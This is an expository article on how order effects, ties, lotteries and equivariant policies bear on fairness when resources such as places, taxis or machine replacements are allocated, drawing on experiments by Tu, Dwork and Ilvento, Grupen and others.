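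| Training, three agents | Changed actions | Steps on which all agents acted alike | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.498 | 0.187 | −34.7 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.01) | 0.196 | 0.739 | −41.8 |
| Stronger penalty (λ = 0.05) | 0.112 | 0.878 | −34.1 |

The weak penalty cut the share of changed actions by more than half and the output error from 0.293 to 0.009. But the agents now acted alike on about three quarters of all steps, up from less than a fifth. The policy with the weak penalty also trained on shuffled inputs, so the penalty may not have caused the whole change. Combining the stronger penalty with a reward for differences between the agents' action probabilities helped little, since the agents still acted alike on 83% of steps.

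With four agents, the penalty of 0.01 made all of them choose the same action on every step, and no action changed after a shuffle. Without a penalty, 33% of actions changed after a shuffle. A penalty of 0.0005 reduced this to 12%, but the agents still chose the same action on 81% of steps. With a penalty of 0.00025, they did so on only 29% of steps, but 37% of actions changed, slightly more than without a penalty.

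It is less clear that uniformity harmed the team's performance. The return measures how well the agents covered the landmarks, and values closer to zero are better. With three agents, the returns varied so much between runs that the differences in the table may be due to chance. With four agents, the completely uniform policy had the best return, −28.0, compared with −58.4 without a penalty, although the paper's text names a different policy as the best. Each four-agent result comes from a single training run, so the ranking and the exact penalty strength at which uniformity sets in are unreliable.

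The networks in all these experiments kept their learned labels for identity and position. The penalty therefore had to suppress differences that the labels kept introducing, and giving every agent the same output is an easy way to do that. A network without such labels has no order effects and needs no penalty, so it can give people different decisions whenever their rows differ. Thakur and Singhal suggest equivariant designs as a possible solution but did not test one.

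## Turning scores into a limited number of places

After an equivariant network scores everyone, a program must turn the scores into decisions that stay within a budget. This step can depend on the order of the list even if the network does not.

### Sharing a divisible budget

If the budget is money or working hours, a softmax can divide it. Applicants A, B and C have scores of 7.0, 7.2 and 6.9, so their shares are

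e^7.0, e^7.2 and e^6.9, each divided by the sum of all three,

or 32.0%, 39.1% and 28.9%. The sum is the same in every order, so each share stays with its owner. Ties cause no difficulty, because people with equal scores get equal shares. A designer who wants to favour the neediest more strongly can multiply the scores by a constant first. With a factor of 20, B gets 98% of the budget.

Rashid and colleagues found that the extra entry for unused capacity in their softmax hardly changed their network's accuracy. The proportion of shares within each group of devices that came within one unit of the correct value was 95.26% with the entry and 95.21% without it.

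### Ties at the cut-off

Places in a programme are indivisible, so the usual method is to sort the scores and select the k highest. This preserves equivariance as long as the last person admitted and the first person rejected have different scores. If their scores are equal, the result depends on how the sort handles ties, and ordinary sorting functions often leave tied entries in their original order. If A and B both score 7.2 and only one place remains, whoever is listed first then gets it. The policy as a whole therefore depends on the order of the list, even though the network that produces the scores is equivariant.

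Ties are common when scores are coarse. Suppose 300 people apply for 100 places, and need is scored as a whole number from 0 to 10. If 80 people score 8 or more and 50 score exactly 7, those 50 compete for the last 20 places. Under the sorting rule, the first 20 of them on the list get in and the other 30 do not. A lottery would give each of the 50 a 40% chance.

Another column, such as waiting time, could break most of these ties without making the result depend on row order, but people with identical rows would still be tied.

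### Why identical people need a lottery

A deterministic equivariant policy must give two people with identical rows the same decision, so it cannot give a single place to just one of them. More training or a larger network cannot change this.

*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) states the general principle that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetry of its input. Swapping two identical people leaves the table unchanged but turns the decisions (1, 0) into (0, 1), so an equivariant function cannot return either outcome alone. It can return the set containing both, because the swap leaves that set unchanged.

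Physicists have the same problem when a beam compressed at its ends can buckle to either side. *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (2025) trains a model for such cases to generate a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. The distribution keeps the symmetry, even though each outcome drawn from it breaks that symmetry.

Suppose 50 people are tied at the cut-off for 20 places. If their rows are identical, a lottery that is equivariant in distribution must make every group of 20 winners equally likely, because reordering identical people can turn any such group into any other. If they have the same score but different rows, equivariance doesn't require equal chances.

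A weaker condition would avoid the lottery. *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2021) proposes letting a network give equal elements different outputs, as long as reordering the input changes at most which of the equal elements gets which output. Breaking ties between identical rows by row number satisfies this condition. That is harmless if the rows are interchangeable objects, but if they are applicants, the row number decides which of two people with identical data gets the place.

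According to the same paper, continuous networks also have difficulty separating elements that are similar but not identical. The top-k step can then give one applicant a place and deny one to another with almost the same score. A lottery in which the chance of a place rises gradually with the score avoids that jump.

### The trap of separate draws

A policy network often returns a probability for each person, and the simplest way to use these probabilities is to make a separate random draw for everybody. Suppose three identical people compete for one place and each wins with probability 1/3. The average number of winners is one, as intended, but the actual number varies:

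| Number of winners | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8/27 |
| 1 | 12/27 = 4/9 |
| 2 | 6/27 |
| 3 | 1/27 |

If three people compete for one place and each wins independently with probability 1/3, exactly one person wins only 4/9 of the time. Each of the three has a 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 chance of being the only winner, and these chances add up to 4/9. The problem remains in larger groups. With 1,000 people, 100 places and an independent 10% chance for each person, the number of winners has a standard deviation of 9.5 and is exactly 100 only about 4% of the time.

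Separate draws are equivariant in distribution, so a test for order effects would not detect this fault. But trying to correct it can introduce an order effect. Suppose the program goes down the list, makes a draw for each person and stops at the first winner. If the first two people lose, it gives the place to the third without a draw. This always fills the place, but the chances are now 1/3 for the first person, 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 for the second and 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for the third.

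The draw therefore has to be joint. For one place, the program can make a single draw in which the three people's chances add up to 1. For several places, it can sample without replacement by drawing one winner, removing that person and drawing the next from the rest. This always fills the right number of places. If the chances in each draw depend only on the scores of the people who remain, it is also equivariant in distribution.

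Systematic sampling, a standard statistical method, selects people at regular intervals down the list from a random starting point. It fills the right number of places and gives each person the right chance of selection. But, as with the earlier coin toss between pairs of rows, who can be selected together depends on list order. Shuffling the list before the draw removes this dependence.

### Adding noise to each row

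The program can also add a random number to each person's score and then select the k highest. If the scores have one decimal place, random numbers between 0 and 0.01 break ties without changing the order of people whose scores differ. Two people could still receive the same random number, but this almost never happens if the random numbers have enough decimal places.

Larger noise also gives people with lower scores a chance. One useful choice is Gumbel noise, which is −log(−log u) for a random number u between 0 and 1. Each person's chance of having the highest total then equals their softmax share. With the shares from the divisible budget, B gets a single place 39.1% of the time, A 32.0% and C 28.9%. Selecting the k highest totals is equivalent to sampling k people without replacement, with softmax chances recalculated after each draw.

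The noise can also enter before the network, as an additional column ε that works like a lottery ticket. An equivariant network satisfies

f(PX, Pε) = P f(X, ε).

If the entries of ε are independent draws from the same distribution, Pε has the same distribution as ε. Therefore f(PX, ε) has the same distribution as f(PX, Pε), which equals P f(X, ε), so the policy is equivariant in distribution. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) uses the same principle for symmetries in general, feeding symmetric noise into an equivariant network to obtain an equivariant distribution.

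Adding noise gives two otherwise identical people different rows, so the network can treat them differently and still be equivariant. Their outputs may remain close if the network is continuous and the noise is small. The network has no built-in limit on the number of winners, so the program still needs a top-k step at the end.

The noise must be new for each decision. Programmers often start a random number generator from a fixed seed to make a run repeatable. With the same seed, row 1 always receives the same noise, so anyone who knows the seed and can sort the file can put a favoured applicant in a row with favourable noise. A programme that needs a reproducible lottery should therefore fix the list first and draw the seed afterwards.

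### Permute, then classify

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, ask how to fill a fixed number of places with a classifier that considers people one at a time. The classifier accepts each person with some probability and satisfies individual fairness, which limits how much the chances of two similar people may differ. Used separately for each person, it could accept too many people or too few. Their procedure, PermuteThenClassify, has four rules:

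1. Put the people in a random order.
2. Go through them in that order and accept each one with the probability from the classifier.
3. Stop when all the places are full.
4. If the number of people left equals the number of places left, accept all of them.

For three identical people and one place, this amounts to shuffling the list and then going down it as before. The chances at the three positions are still 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9, but everyone is equally likely to be at each position, so each person's overall chance is 1/3.

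Dwork and Ilvento prove that the procedure never makes the difference between two people's chances larger than it was in the classifier. Take two people u and v, whom the classifier accepts with probabilities p(u) and p(v), and pair each order with the one in which they have swapped positions. Everything before the earlier of the two positions is the same in both orders, so the chances of u and v there differ by at most |p(u) − p(v)|. At the later position, a person's chance also depends on whether the earlier person was accepted. Suppose only one place is left for the two of them, and other people are still waiting behind them. The later person gets it only if the classifier rejects the earlier one and accepts the later one. That probability is (1 − p(v))p(u) if u is later and (1 − p(u))p(v) if v is later, and the difference is again p(u) − p(v). The remaining cases give the same difference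 or none. The bound holds for every pair of orders, so it also holds for the average over all orders.

Other joint draws may not have this property. Suppose the classifier would accept A with probability 0.3, B with 0.5 and C with 0.2, and there are two places. All four methods in the table fill exactly two places and are equivariant in distribution, but each person's chance of getting a place depends on the method.

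| Method | A | B | C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws, repeated until exactly two people win | 0.682 | 0.864 | 0.455 | 0.227 |
| Sampling without replacement | 0.675 | 0.839 | 0.486 | 0.189 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.577 | 0.075 |
| Weighted sampling of pairs | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.050 |

The classifier scores A 0.1 higher than C. If individual fairness allows no larger difference between them, the first two methods violate it.

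In the last method, Dwork and Ilvento's alternative, the program draws a whole group at once. Each group's probability is proportional to the sum of its members' acceptance probabilities. The pairs AB, AC and BC have sums of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, so their chances are 40%, 25% and 35%. The fairness guarantee holds if the classifier would accept at least one person on average. Otherwise, the method can exaggerate a tiny advantage. If one person has an acceptance probability of 0.01 and everybody else has zero, every group with a positive sum contains that person, so they are certain to get a place. The method also takes a lot of computation, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100.

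PermuteThenClassify takes little computation, but its results can be close to a plain lottery if the classifier doesn't suit the number of places. Suppose a classifier accepts 1% of people and a programme must fill 500 places from 1,000 applicants. The procedure accepts about five of the first 505 people and then has to take the remaining 495, regardless of need. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) proves that the procedure still never reverses the classifier's ranking. If the classifier is at least as likely to accept x as y, a group that includes x is at least as likely to be selected as the same group with y in place of x. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020) looks for the most useful selection that satisfies the fairness condition.

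Shuffling is possible only when the whole list is available. Employers often have to answer applicants as they arrive, and Dwork and Ilvento point out that people with friends at a company tend to hear about its vacancies first. If the employer knows how many people will apply, it can randomly choose in advance which positions in the order of arrival to accept. This is fair whatever order people arrive in, but it ignores qualifications. If the number is unknown, no method can both fill every place and guarantee individual fairness. With n places, the employer must accept the first n applicants in case nobody else comes, so the next applicant has no chance, however similar they are to those accepted. *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities* (2021) studies applicants who arrive one at a time under a relaxed fairness condition.

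### Choosing numbers before names

A policy can also decide how many people get each action before the individuals are chosen. In work on taxi platforms, Tu and colleagues call such a rule a count policy. Its input is the number of people in each state, and its output is the number of people in each state who get each action. For example, if five taxis are idle in a zone, the policy might decide that two should pick up passengers and three should wait. Reordering the list of taxis doesn't change the counts, so this first step cannot depend on how the taxis are numbered.

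The counts must also respect limits, such as the number of waiting passengers, so a program computes them from the network's outputs. The network sets how much of each resource to use, how to divide the people in each state among broad categories of action, and a priority for each combination of state and action. The program then draws combinations at random in proportion to their priorities, skipping any that no longer fit. After each draw, it adds one person to that combination's count and subtracts the resources the action uses. Anyone left over gets a default action that uses no resources.

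The second step assigns the actions to particular people. Tu and colleagues list all the assignments that produce the chosen counts and give each the same probability:

probability of an assignment = probability of its counts / number of assignments with those counts.

With five idle taxis and two passengers, there are 10 possible pairs of drivers. Each pair is chosen with probability 1/10, so each driver picks up a passenger with probability 2/5. Because the program chooses both drivers in one draw, it always sends exactly two. The complete policy is equivariant in distribution.

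This two-step method suits groups in which many people are in the same state. If every row is unique, each count is zero or one, so choosing the counts determines what each person gets. A designer could put similar people into the same category, but the lottery would then ignore any differences between them.

### The taxi experiment

Tu and colleagues tested how much the second step matters in a simulation of four taxi zones in Midtown Manhattan, based on New York taxi records. Every three minutes, a learned policy set prices and chose how many taxis to send on each route. The researchers ran the same policy with the random assignment of routes to drivers and with an assignment that always chose the lowest-numbered taxis first.

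They measured fairness with a generalized Gini function, which gives larger weights to people who are worse off. The driver with the lowest income gets the largest weight, and each driver after that, in order of income, gets half the weight of the one before. For four drivers, the weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. If each earns 70, the average and the Gini score are both 70. If they earn 40, 60, 80 and 100, the average is still 70, but the score falls to 54.7.

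The table shows the results for random assignment when the policy could set a separate price for each pair of origin and destination. Income is discounted, so later earnings count for less.

| Taxis | Average income | Gini score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.18 | 70.64 |
| 20 | 62.34 | 60.71 |
| 30 | 54.74 | 52.82 |
| 40 | 49.61 | 47.71 |
| 50 | 47.70 | 46.01 |
| 60 | 45.91 | 44.24 |

The Gini score is only 2% to 4% below the average at every fleet size. Random assignment gives all drivers the same prospects, so this difference probably comes from luck over a limited number of simulated days.

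When the taxis with the lowest numbers went first, average income was similar, but the Gini score was clearly lower. Tu and colleagues show this comparison in a graph and give no figures for the biased rule, so the exact size of the loss is unclear. The policy still served the same number of passengers at the same prices, which kept total income about the same, but low-numbered taxis had priority whenever they were idle. Over a day of 200 decisions, these small advantages accumulated for the same drivers. Measuring only average income would not have revealed the problem.

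A platform could also use the second step to help drivers who have earned little so far. This is equivariant if each driver's income is part of their row. Tu and colleagues included a rule that gave priority to the drivers with the lowest income in a larger simulation with 15 zones. With 60 taxis, it scored 260 on the sum of the platform's income and the drivers' Gini score, compared with 421 for the learned policy with random assignment. But the rule used a fixed price and never sent empty taxis to busier zones, so the comparison does not show that giving priority to low earners caused the lower score. The rule also broke ties by taxi number, and since all drivers started the day with no income, those with the lowest numbers had the first choice of passengers.

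## What symmetry guarantees when resources are allocated repeatedly

A programme that allocates places or treatments for years has to consider how each decision affects people's later needs, and its designers may want to favour those who are doing worst. In 2024, Tu and colleagues proved that when the people are identical, designers can achieve this by maximising the total benefit with a policy that is equivariant in distribution, without a special fairness objective.

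### The model

Their model is a weakly coupled Markov decision process. Each of N people is in some state, such as healthy or ill, and in every period the policy chooses an action for each person, such as treating them or waiting. A person's state and action determine their reward and the probabilities of their next state, and nobody else's state or action affects either. The people are linked only by limits on shared resources,

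d(a₁) + … + d(a_N) ≤ b,

where d(a) is the amount that action a uses and b is the budget per period. One action uses nothing, so the policy can always stay within the limits.

The value of the policy to person i is the expected total of their rewards, with later rewards counting less:

Vᵢ = E[rᵢ₀ + γrᵢ₁ + γ²rᵢ₂ + …].

Here rᵢₜ is the reward in period t and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

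The result requires three kinds of symmetry:

1. Everyone has the same possible states and actions, the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving between states.
2. The same action uses the same resources for everyone.
3. Reordering a list of starting states does not change its probability.

People can be in different states at any time. They only have to respond in the same way to an action in a given state.

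### The generalized Gini function

Tu and colleagues measure fairness with the generalized Gini function, as they later did in the taxi experiment. If v₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍N₎ are people's values from lowest to highest, it is

G(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + … + w_Nv₍N₎,

where the weights add up to 1 and never increase. If all the weights are equal, G is the average. If w₁ = 1 and the rest are 0, it is the lowest value in the group. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists originally devised the function to measure inequality of income.

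*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) uses this function because it has three properties when the weights are positive and strictly decreasing. It rises when anyone gains and nobody loses. It does not depend on who has which value, because it sorts the values first. It also rises when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the values (10, 0) give a welfare of 2.5. Moving 2 from the richer person to the poorer one gives (8, 2) and raises welfare to 3.5, and an equal split raises it to 5.

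G is also concave, meaning that the welfare of an average of several outcomes is at least the average of their welfares. In the example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have a welfare of 2.5, and their average, (5, 5), has a welfare of 5.

### Averaging over all relabellings

Suppose A and B are identical and there is one place per period, worth 1 to whoever gets it. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always gives the place to A produces the values (10, 0). Tu and colleagues' proof takes four steps to turn any such policy into one that treats everyone alike.

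1. *Relabel the policy.* For each permutation Q, define a policy that treats people as the original would if they had exchanged places: π^Q(a | s) = π(Qa | Qs). Since the people are identical, the histories under the new policy are the old ones with the people's roles exchanged, and have the same probabilities. The values are therefore also the same, but belong to different people. In the example, swapping A and B produces the policy that always serves B, with values (0, 10).

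2. *Average the policies.* For each relabelled policy, count how often it is expected to take each joint action a in each joint state s, with later periods counting less. Average these counts over all N! relabellings and call the result q(s, a). The new policy chooses a in state s with a probability equal to q(s, a) divided by the sum of q(s, a′) over all actions a′. By a standard theorem about Markov decision processes, its own counts are exactly q. In the example, "serve A" has a count of 10 under one policy and 0 under the other, so its average is 5. The average for "serve B" is also 5, so the new policy tosses a fair coin in every period.

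3. *Compute the new values.* Each person's new value is the average of their values under the relabelled policies. Any one of the original values goes to person i in (N − 1)! of the N! relabellings, so person i's new value is (N − 1)!/N! × (V₁ + … + V_N). This is the mean of the original values, V̄, and it is the same for everybody.

4. *Compare the welfare.* Let ρ be the fairness measure and V the list of original values. Then

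ρ(V) = average of ρ(QV) ≤ ρ(average of QV) = ρ(V̄, …, V̄) = V̄.

The first equality holds because ρ ignores order, the inequality holds because ρ is concave, and the last equality holds because a group's welfare is V̄ when everyone in it has the value V̄.

Averaging therefore never lowers welfare, and in the example it raises welfare from 2.5 to 5. The second step averages the counts instead of the action probabilities because different policies can reach the same state at different rates. Simply averaging their action probabilities in that state would give too much weight to a policy that rarely reaches it.

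### The reduction theorem

The last line of the proof also shows that no policy's welfare can exceed the mean value it produces. Averaging a policy with the highest possible total value over all relabellings leaves its mean unchanged and makes its welfare equal to that mean. No other policy can have higher welfare, because its welfare is at most its own mean, which is no higher than the averaged policy's mean.

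The theorem is that a policy with the highest total value among those equivariant in distribution is also optimal for every fairness measure in the class, even compared with policies that are not equivariant. The designers don't have to agree on how much extra weight the worst-off should get, since the same policy is best for all permitted weights. They also don't have to give up any total value to make expected values fair.

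In their 2026 extension, Tu and colleagues prove a similar result for systems with a central platform, such as the taxi service. The objective is now the platform's value plus λ times the participants' welfare, where λ ≥ 0 sets how much welfare counts. If the platform's income and future state depend only on what the drivers do and not on which driver does it, averaging over relabellings of the drivers does not change the platform's value. The best policy therefore maximises the platform's value plus λ times the drivers' mean value.

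The proof works for any measure that is concave, doesn't depend on the order of the people, and equals the common value when everyone has the same value. The 2026 definition also requires that welfare never fall when no one's value falls. The table compares always serving A with tossing a coin in every period.

| Measure | Always A: (10, 0) | Coin toss: (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
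| Geometric mean | 0 | 5 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 5 |
| Number of people with at least 6 | 1 | 0 |

The last measure is outside the class because it is not concave, and averaging gives a worse result under it. If a value below 6 is useless to anyone, sharing the places equally helps nobody. The class also excludes measures that give named individuals extra weight, because these depend on who has which value.

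### Tests on machines

Tu and colleagues tested their method on identical machines that wear out. Each machine has three levels of wear, and replacing it makes it new again, but only a limited number can be replaced in each period. In the first cost scenario, running a machine costs 1, 2.7 or 7.4 depending on its wear, and replacing it costs 6. In the second, running costs are 0, 1 or 4, so replacing a machine always costs more immediately than running it. They rescaled the costs so that the highest was 1, then subtracted them from 1 to get the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the largest possible value was 20. They scored each policy with a generalized Gini function in which each weight was half the previous one.

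The learned policy was the count policy from the previous section, trained only to maximize the machines' average reward. The researchers trained one version for each number of machines and another on groups of two to five. They also trained an ordinary network, which received the machines' states as a list, and it had no fairness objective either. The Whittle index policy, a standard method for such problems, calculates a priority for each state and replaces the machines with the highest priorities.

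| Policy | First scenario, 2 machines | First scenario, 5 machines | Second scenario, 2 machines | Second scenario, 5 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 14.19 | 13.77 | 16.17 | 15.91 |
| Count policy, one group size | 14.12 | 12.96 | 16.14 | 15.87 |
| Count policy, several group sizes | 14.11 | 13.28 | 16.14 | 15.86 |
| Whittle index | 14.07 | 12.47 | 16.17 | 15.86 |
| Ordinary network | 13.56 | 12.83 | 15.36 | 14.73 |
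| Best immediate reward | 12.59 | 12.08 | 6.61 | 6.70 |
| Equal turns | 10.05 | 11.87 | 9.73 | 14.64 |
| Most worn first | 5.84 | 10.01 | 3.11 | 9.25 |
| Random | 9.67 | 8.95 | 10.15 | 11.98 |

With five machines, the count policies came within 0.3% of the best possible Gini score in the second scenario, although they weren't trained on that score. In the first scenario they fell 4% to 6% short. The theorem guarantees that the two goals have the same optimum, but training may not reach it. The ordinary network did worse than the count policies in all four columns, but it also had a different kind of input and output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

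Two of the simple rules sound fair but did badly. With two machines in the second scenario, replacing the most worn machine first scored only 3.11, and replacing each machine in turn scored 9.73. Both rules probably replaced machines far too often, since a replacement is expensive and two machines don't need one every period. Taking turns did much better with five machines, when each machine's turn came less often. Giving everyone the same amount of a resource can leave everyone worse off than they would be under a policy that accounts for the resource's effect.

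The theorem also makes exact solutions easier to compute. For seven machines, a linear program that maximised the Gini score directly had 2,236 constraints and took 864 seconds, including 138 seconds for solving. A program that maximised the average reward, using only the number of machines in each state, had 36 constraints and took 205 seconds. Almost all of that time was spent preparing the data, and solving took 0.16 seconds.

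### Equal expectations and unequal lives

The theorem equalises expected values, but what people receive can be very unequal. Suppose a policy tosses a coin once and gives all 10 places to the winner. A and B each have an expected value of 5, so welfare calculated from their expected values is 5, but one of them will receive 10 places and the other none.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore calculate the welfare of each possible history and then average the results. For a concave welfare measure, this average is never higher than the welfare of the expected values. The table shows both calculations for A and B, with Gini weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

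| Policy | Expected values | Welfare of expected values | Average welfare of actual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve A | 10, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Toss a coin once, always serve the winner | 5, 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Toss a coin in every period | 5, 5 | 5 | about 4.5 |
| Toss a coin once, then take turns | 5, 5 | 5 | 4.87 |

The theorem does not distinguish between the last three policies. Tossing a coin in every period, the policy constructed in the proof, evens out much of the luck over time, but there is still a one in four chance that the same person gets all of the first three places. Taking turns does better, with actual values of 5.26 for the person who goes first and 4.74 for the other.

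To take turns, a policy must remember who had the last place. Siddique and colleagues proved that maximising the welfare of expected values doesn't require such memory, because there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Fan and colleagues show that maximising the average welfare of actual values can require it. In their example, an assistant buys dessert for a household whose members have different tastes, and what it should buy this week depends on whose favourite it bought before.

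Finding the best policy is also harder. Fan and colleagues show that, with the geometric mean as the measure, even getting within a certain fixed factor of the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The proof takes the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently and recasts it as a policy problem, where items arrive one at a time and the policy gives each to one person. A good policy would then also solve the division problem. An efficient method does exist for the geometric mean of expected values. Fan and colleagues' own algorithm tracks the total each person has received and chooses the action with the highest estimated welfare, counting both past and future rewards.

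Equal totals may not be enough either. If A gets every place for ten years and B gets every place for the next ten, both end up with the same number of places, but B has waited ten years to get any. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) that fairness often depends on the history of decisions and needs checking along the way. Among other notions, they distinguish fairness at all times from fairness at regular intervals.

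A complete record of past benefits can make learning impractical, because the number of possible records keeps growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons (2025)* proposes keeping a running total in which older benefits gradually fade, so the total stays bounded however long the programme runs. If each person's total starts at zero, loses 10% of its value each period and gains at most 1 per period, it never exceeds 10. A designer can store this total as a column in each person's row, and the policy can then favour people who have recently received little and still be equivariant.

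### When people differ

Real people seldom respond identically to the same treatment. A designer can try to restore the symmetry by treating these differences as part of each person's state. Age or a chronic illness then becomes a state that changes slowly or never, and everyone follows the same rules from different starting points. The theorem applies if everyone had the same chance of each starting point, but it guarantees equality only before people know their starting points.

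Suppose a place is worth 2 per period to someone in good health and 1 to someone in poor health, and nobody's health ever changes. Either A or B is in good health, with equal probability, and the other is in poor health. Always serving the healthier person produces the highest total over ten periods, 20. Before they know who is healthier, both expect 10. Once they know, one person's value is 20 and the other's is 0, for a Gini welfare of 5. Giving the healthier person the place only a third of the time would make both values 6.67, which would raise welfare to 6.67 but lower the total to 13.3. Both policies are equivariant, so the choice between them depends on whether fairness should apply before or after people know their health.

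Siddique and colleagues describe a related difficulty with discounted rewards. The fairest policy from one starting state may not be the fairest from a state the group reaches later, which gives the people in charge a reason to change the policy midway.

Tu and colleagues' linear program can still maximise the Gini score directly when people differ, but it needs a constraint for every possible joint state, so it is practical only for small groups. In their 2026 paper, they suggest sorting people into a few types and requiring symmetry only within each type. Much of the proof would still apply. Averaging over relabellings that exchange only people of the same type gives everyone the mean value of their type, and this cannot lower welfare. The policy would then need only the number of people of each type in each state. But different policies could again maximise the total and the fairness measure,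 as happens with A and B once their health is known, so the designers would have to decide how much one type should give up for another.

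## When a team needs its members to do different things

People who share a budget affect each other only through that budget, but members of a team also depend on what their teammates do. The team may do best if one person always has the same job. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) studied how such a team is affected when its policy must be equivariant. They called their method "fairness through equivariance", or Fair-E.

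### The pursuit game

In the simulation, three pursuers chase one evader. At each step, every pursuer chooses a direction and moves at a fixed speed. The evader follows a formula that drives it away from the pursuers, especially the nearest ones. A capture earns 50 points, and each step without one subtracts 0.1. The evader moves at a speed of 1.0, so a faster pursuer can catch it alone, but slower pursuers have to trap it together. The researchers therefore treat the pursuers' speed as a measure of skill.

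Each pursuer trained its own network for 125,000 games, while the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4. The researchers tested the networks at fixed speeds, with 100 games for each of five training runs. When pursuers earned points only for their own captures, success dropped quickly at speeds of 1.0 and below. When each pursuer received the team's total, performance held up down to a speed of 0.5.

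In the successful teams, two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, who made most of the captures. Nobody had programmed these roles or chosen the capturer. All three received the same points in training, so the inequality was in how many captures each made. That could still matter in a human team, for example if captures led to promotion.

### Team fairness

Grupen and colleagues distinguish characteristics that affect performance, such as maximum speed, from sensitive ones that should not, such as identity or membership of a minority. Let R be the rewards that members earn through their own contributions and Z their sensitive characteristics. A team is exactly fair if

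I(R; Z) = H(R) − H(R | Z) = 0.

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about R. I(R; Z) is zero only if knowing who someone is does not help predict their reward. A team is approximately fair if I(R; Z) is at most some small number ε.

In the experiment, Z is the pursuer's number. The score is the entropy of an even split of captures minus the entropy of the actual split. An even split among three pursuers has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If one pursuer makes 80% of the captures and the others make 10% each, the entropy is 0.92 bits and the score is 0.66. If one pursuer makes all the captures, the score is 1.58.

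A team can also score low because it fails. The ordinary teams scored low at speeds below 0.9, too. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to failed hunts, since all members share equally in a failure.

### From shared weights to equal rewards

The researchers prove that equivariance produces exact team fairness under two assumptions. The members must be identical apart from their sensitive characteristics, and their starting positions must be exchangeable, so that swapping two members' positions gives an equally likely start. The proof has three steps, in which σ is any reordering of the members:

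1. If all members use the same network weights, the joint policy is equivariant: π(σs) = σπ(s) for every state s.
2. The symmetry extends to whole games. The probability of a game is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probabilities of every joint action and every next state. Reordering identical members throughout the game changes none of these factors. The team is therefore as likely to get from s₁ to a final state s_T as from σs₁ to σs_T.
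3. Any list of rewards is then as likely as the same list in another order. If pursuer 1 is the only one to make a capture in 20% of games, the same is true of pursuers 2 and 3. Everyone has the same distribution of rewards, so I(R; Z) = 0.

Sharing weights is not enough to make a team's policy equivariant. Suppose three pursuers use identical networks, and each network receives the same list of positions and returns the direction from the pursuer in row 1 to the evader. Swapping rows 1 and 2 then changes the direction for all three pursuers. For the policy to be equivariant, the shared network needs an input that identifies its own pursuer's row, and its output must not depend on the order of the teammates.

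The second step depends on the members being interchangeable. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) defines two members as interchangeable if swapping their policies swaps their expected rewards, whatever those policies are. The definition allows states, actions and observations to be relabelled to match. The paper shows that members can fail this test even if they receive the same reward. For example, a slow pursuer may receive the same reward as a fast one but be unable to take its place.

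### What happened to the equivariant team

With Fair-E, the pursuers shared their weights. At a speed of 1.0 they split the captures much more evenly than the ordinary team, and their fairness score was better at every speed. But once their speed dropped below 0.9, their success fell much more sharply than the ordinary team's. A simple rule that sent every pursuer straight at the evader was also fair, but it too caught the evader less reliably when the pursuers were slow.

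An equivariant policy can give team members different jobs, although Grupen and colleagues conclude that Fair-E prevents the team from assigning roles. They argue that Fair-E forces πᵢ(s) = πⱼ(s), while roles require two members to act differently in the same state. But equivariance forces two members to act alike only if their rows are identical, and pursuers in different places have different rows. For example, the rule "the pursuer nearest the evader attacks and the others block its escape" is equivariant. Equivariance only rules out assigning jobs by index, such as always making pursuer 3 the capturer.

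Under the paper's assumptions, an equivariant team can in principle do as well as any other. Sorting the pursuers from west to east before applying the best plan makes the policy equivariant, as long as no two are in exactly the same place. The pursuers are identical, so renaming them does not make the plan worse. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) also notes that a team problem with exact symmetry has an equivariant optimal policy. A good equivariant policy therefore exists, and the drop in success shows that training did not find it. One possible reason is that sorting can make the best policy change abruptly, which is hard for a smooth network to learn.

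### When different jobs pay

Whether a team needs roles depends on how it earns its reward. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, consider members who divide their effort among several tasks. The table applies their analysis to two members, each with one unit of effort, and two tasks.

| What the team's reward measures | Best result if both act alike | Best result if they may differ |
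|---|---|---|
| The larger effort on each task, then the lower of the two results | 0.5 | 1 |
| The average effort on each task, then the lower of the two results | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The larger effort on each task, then the higher of the two results | 1 | 1 |

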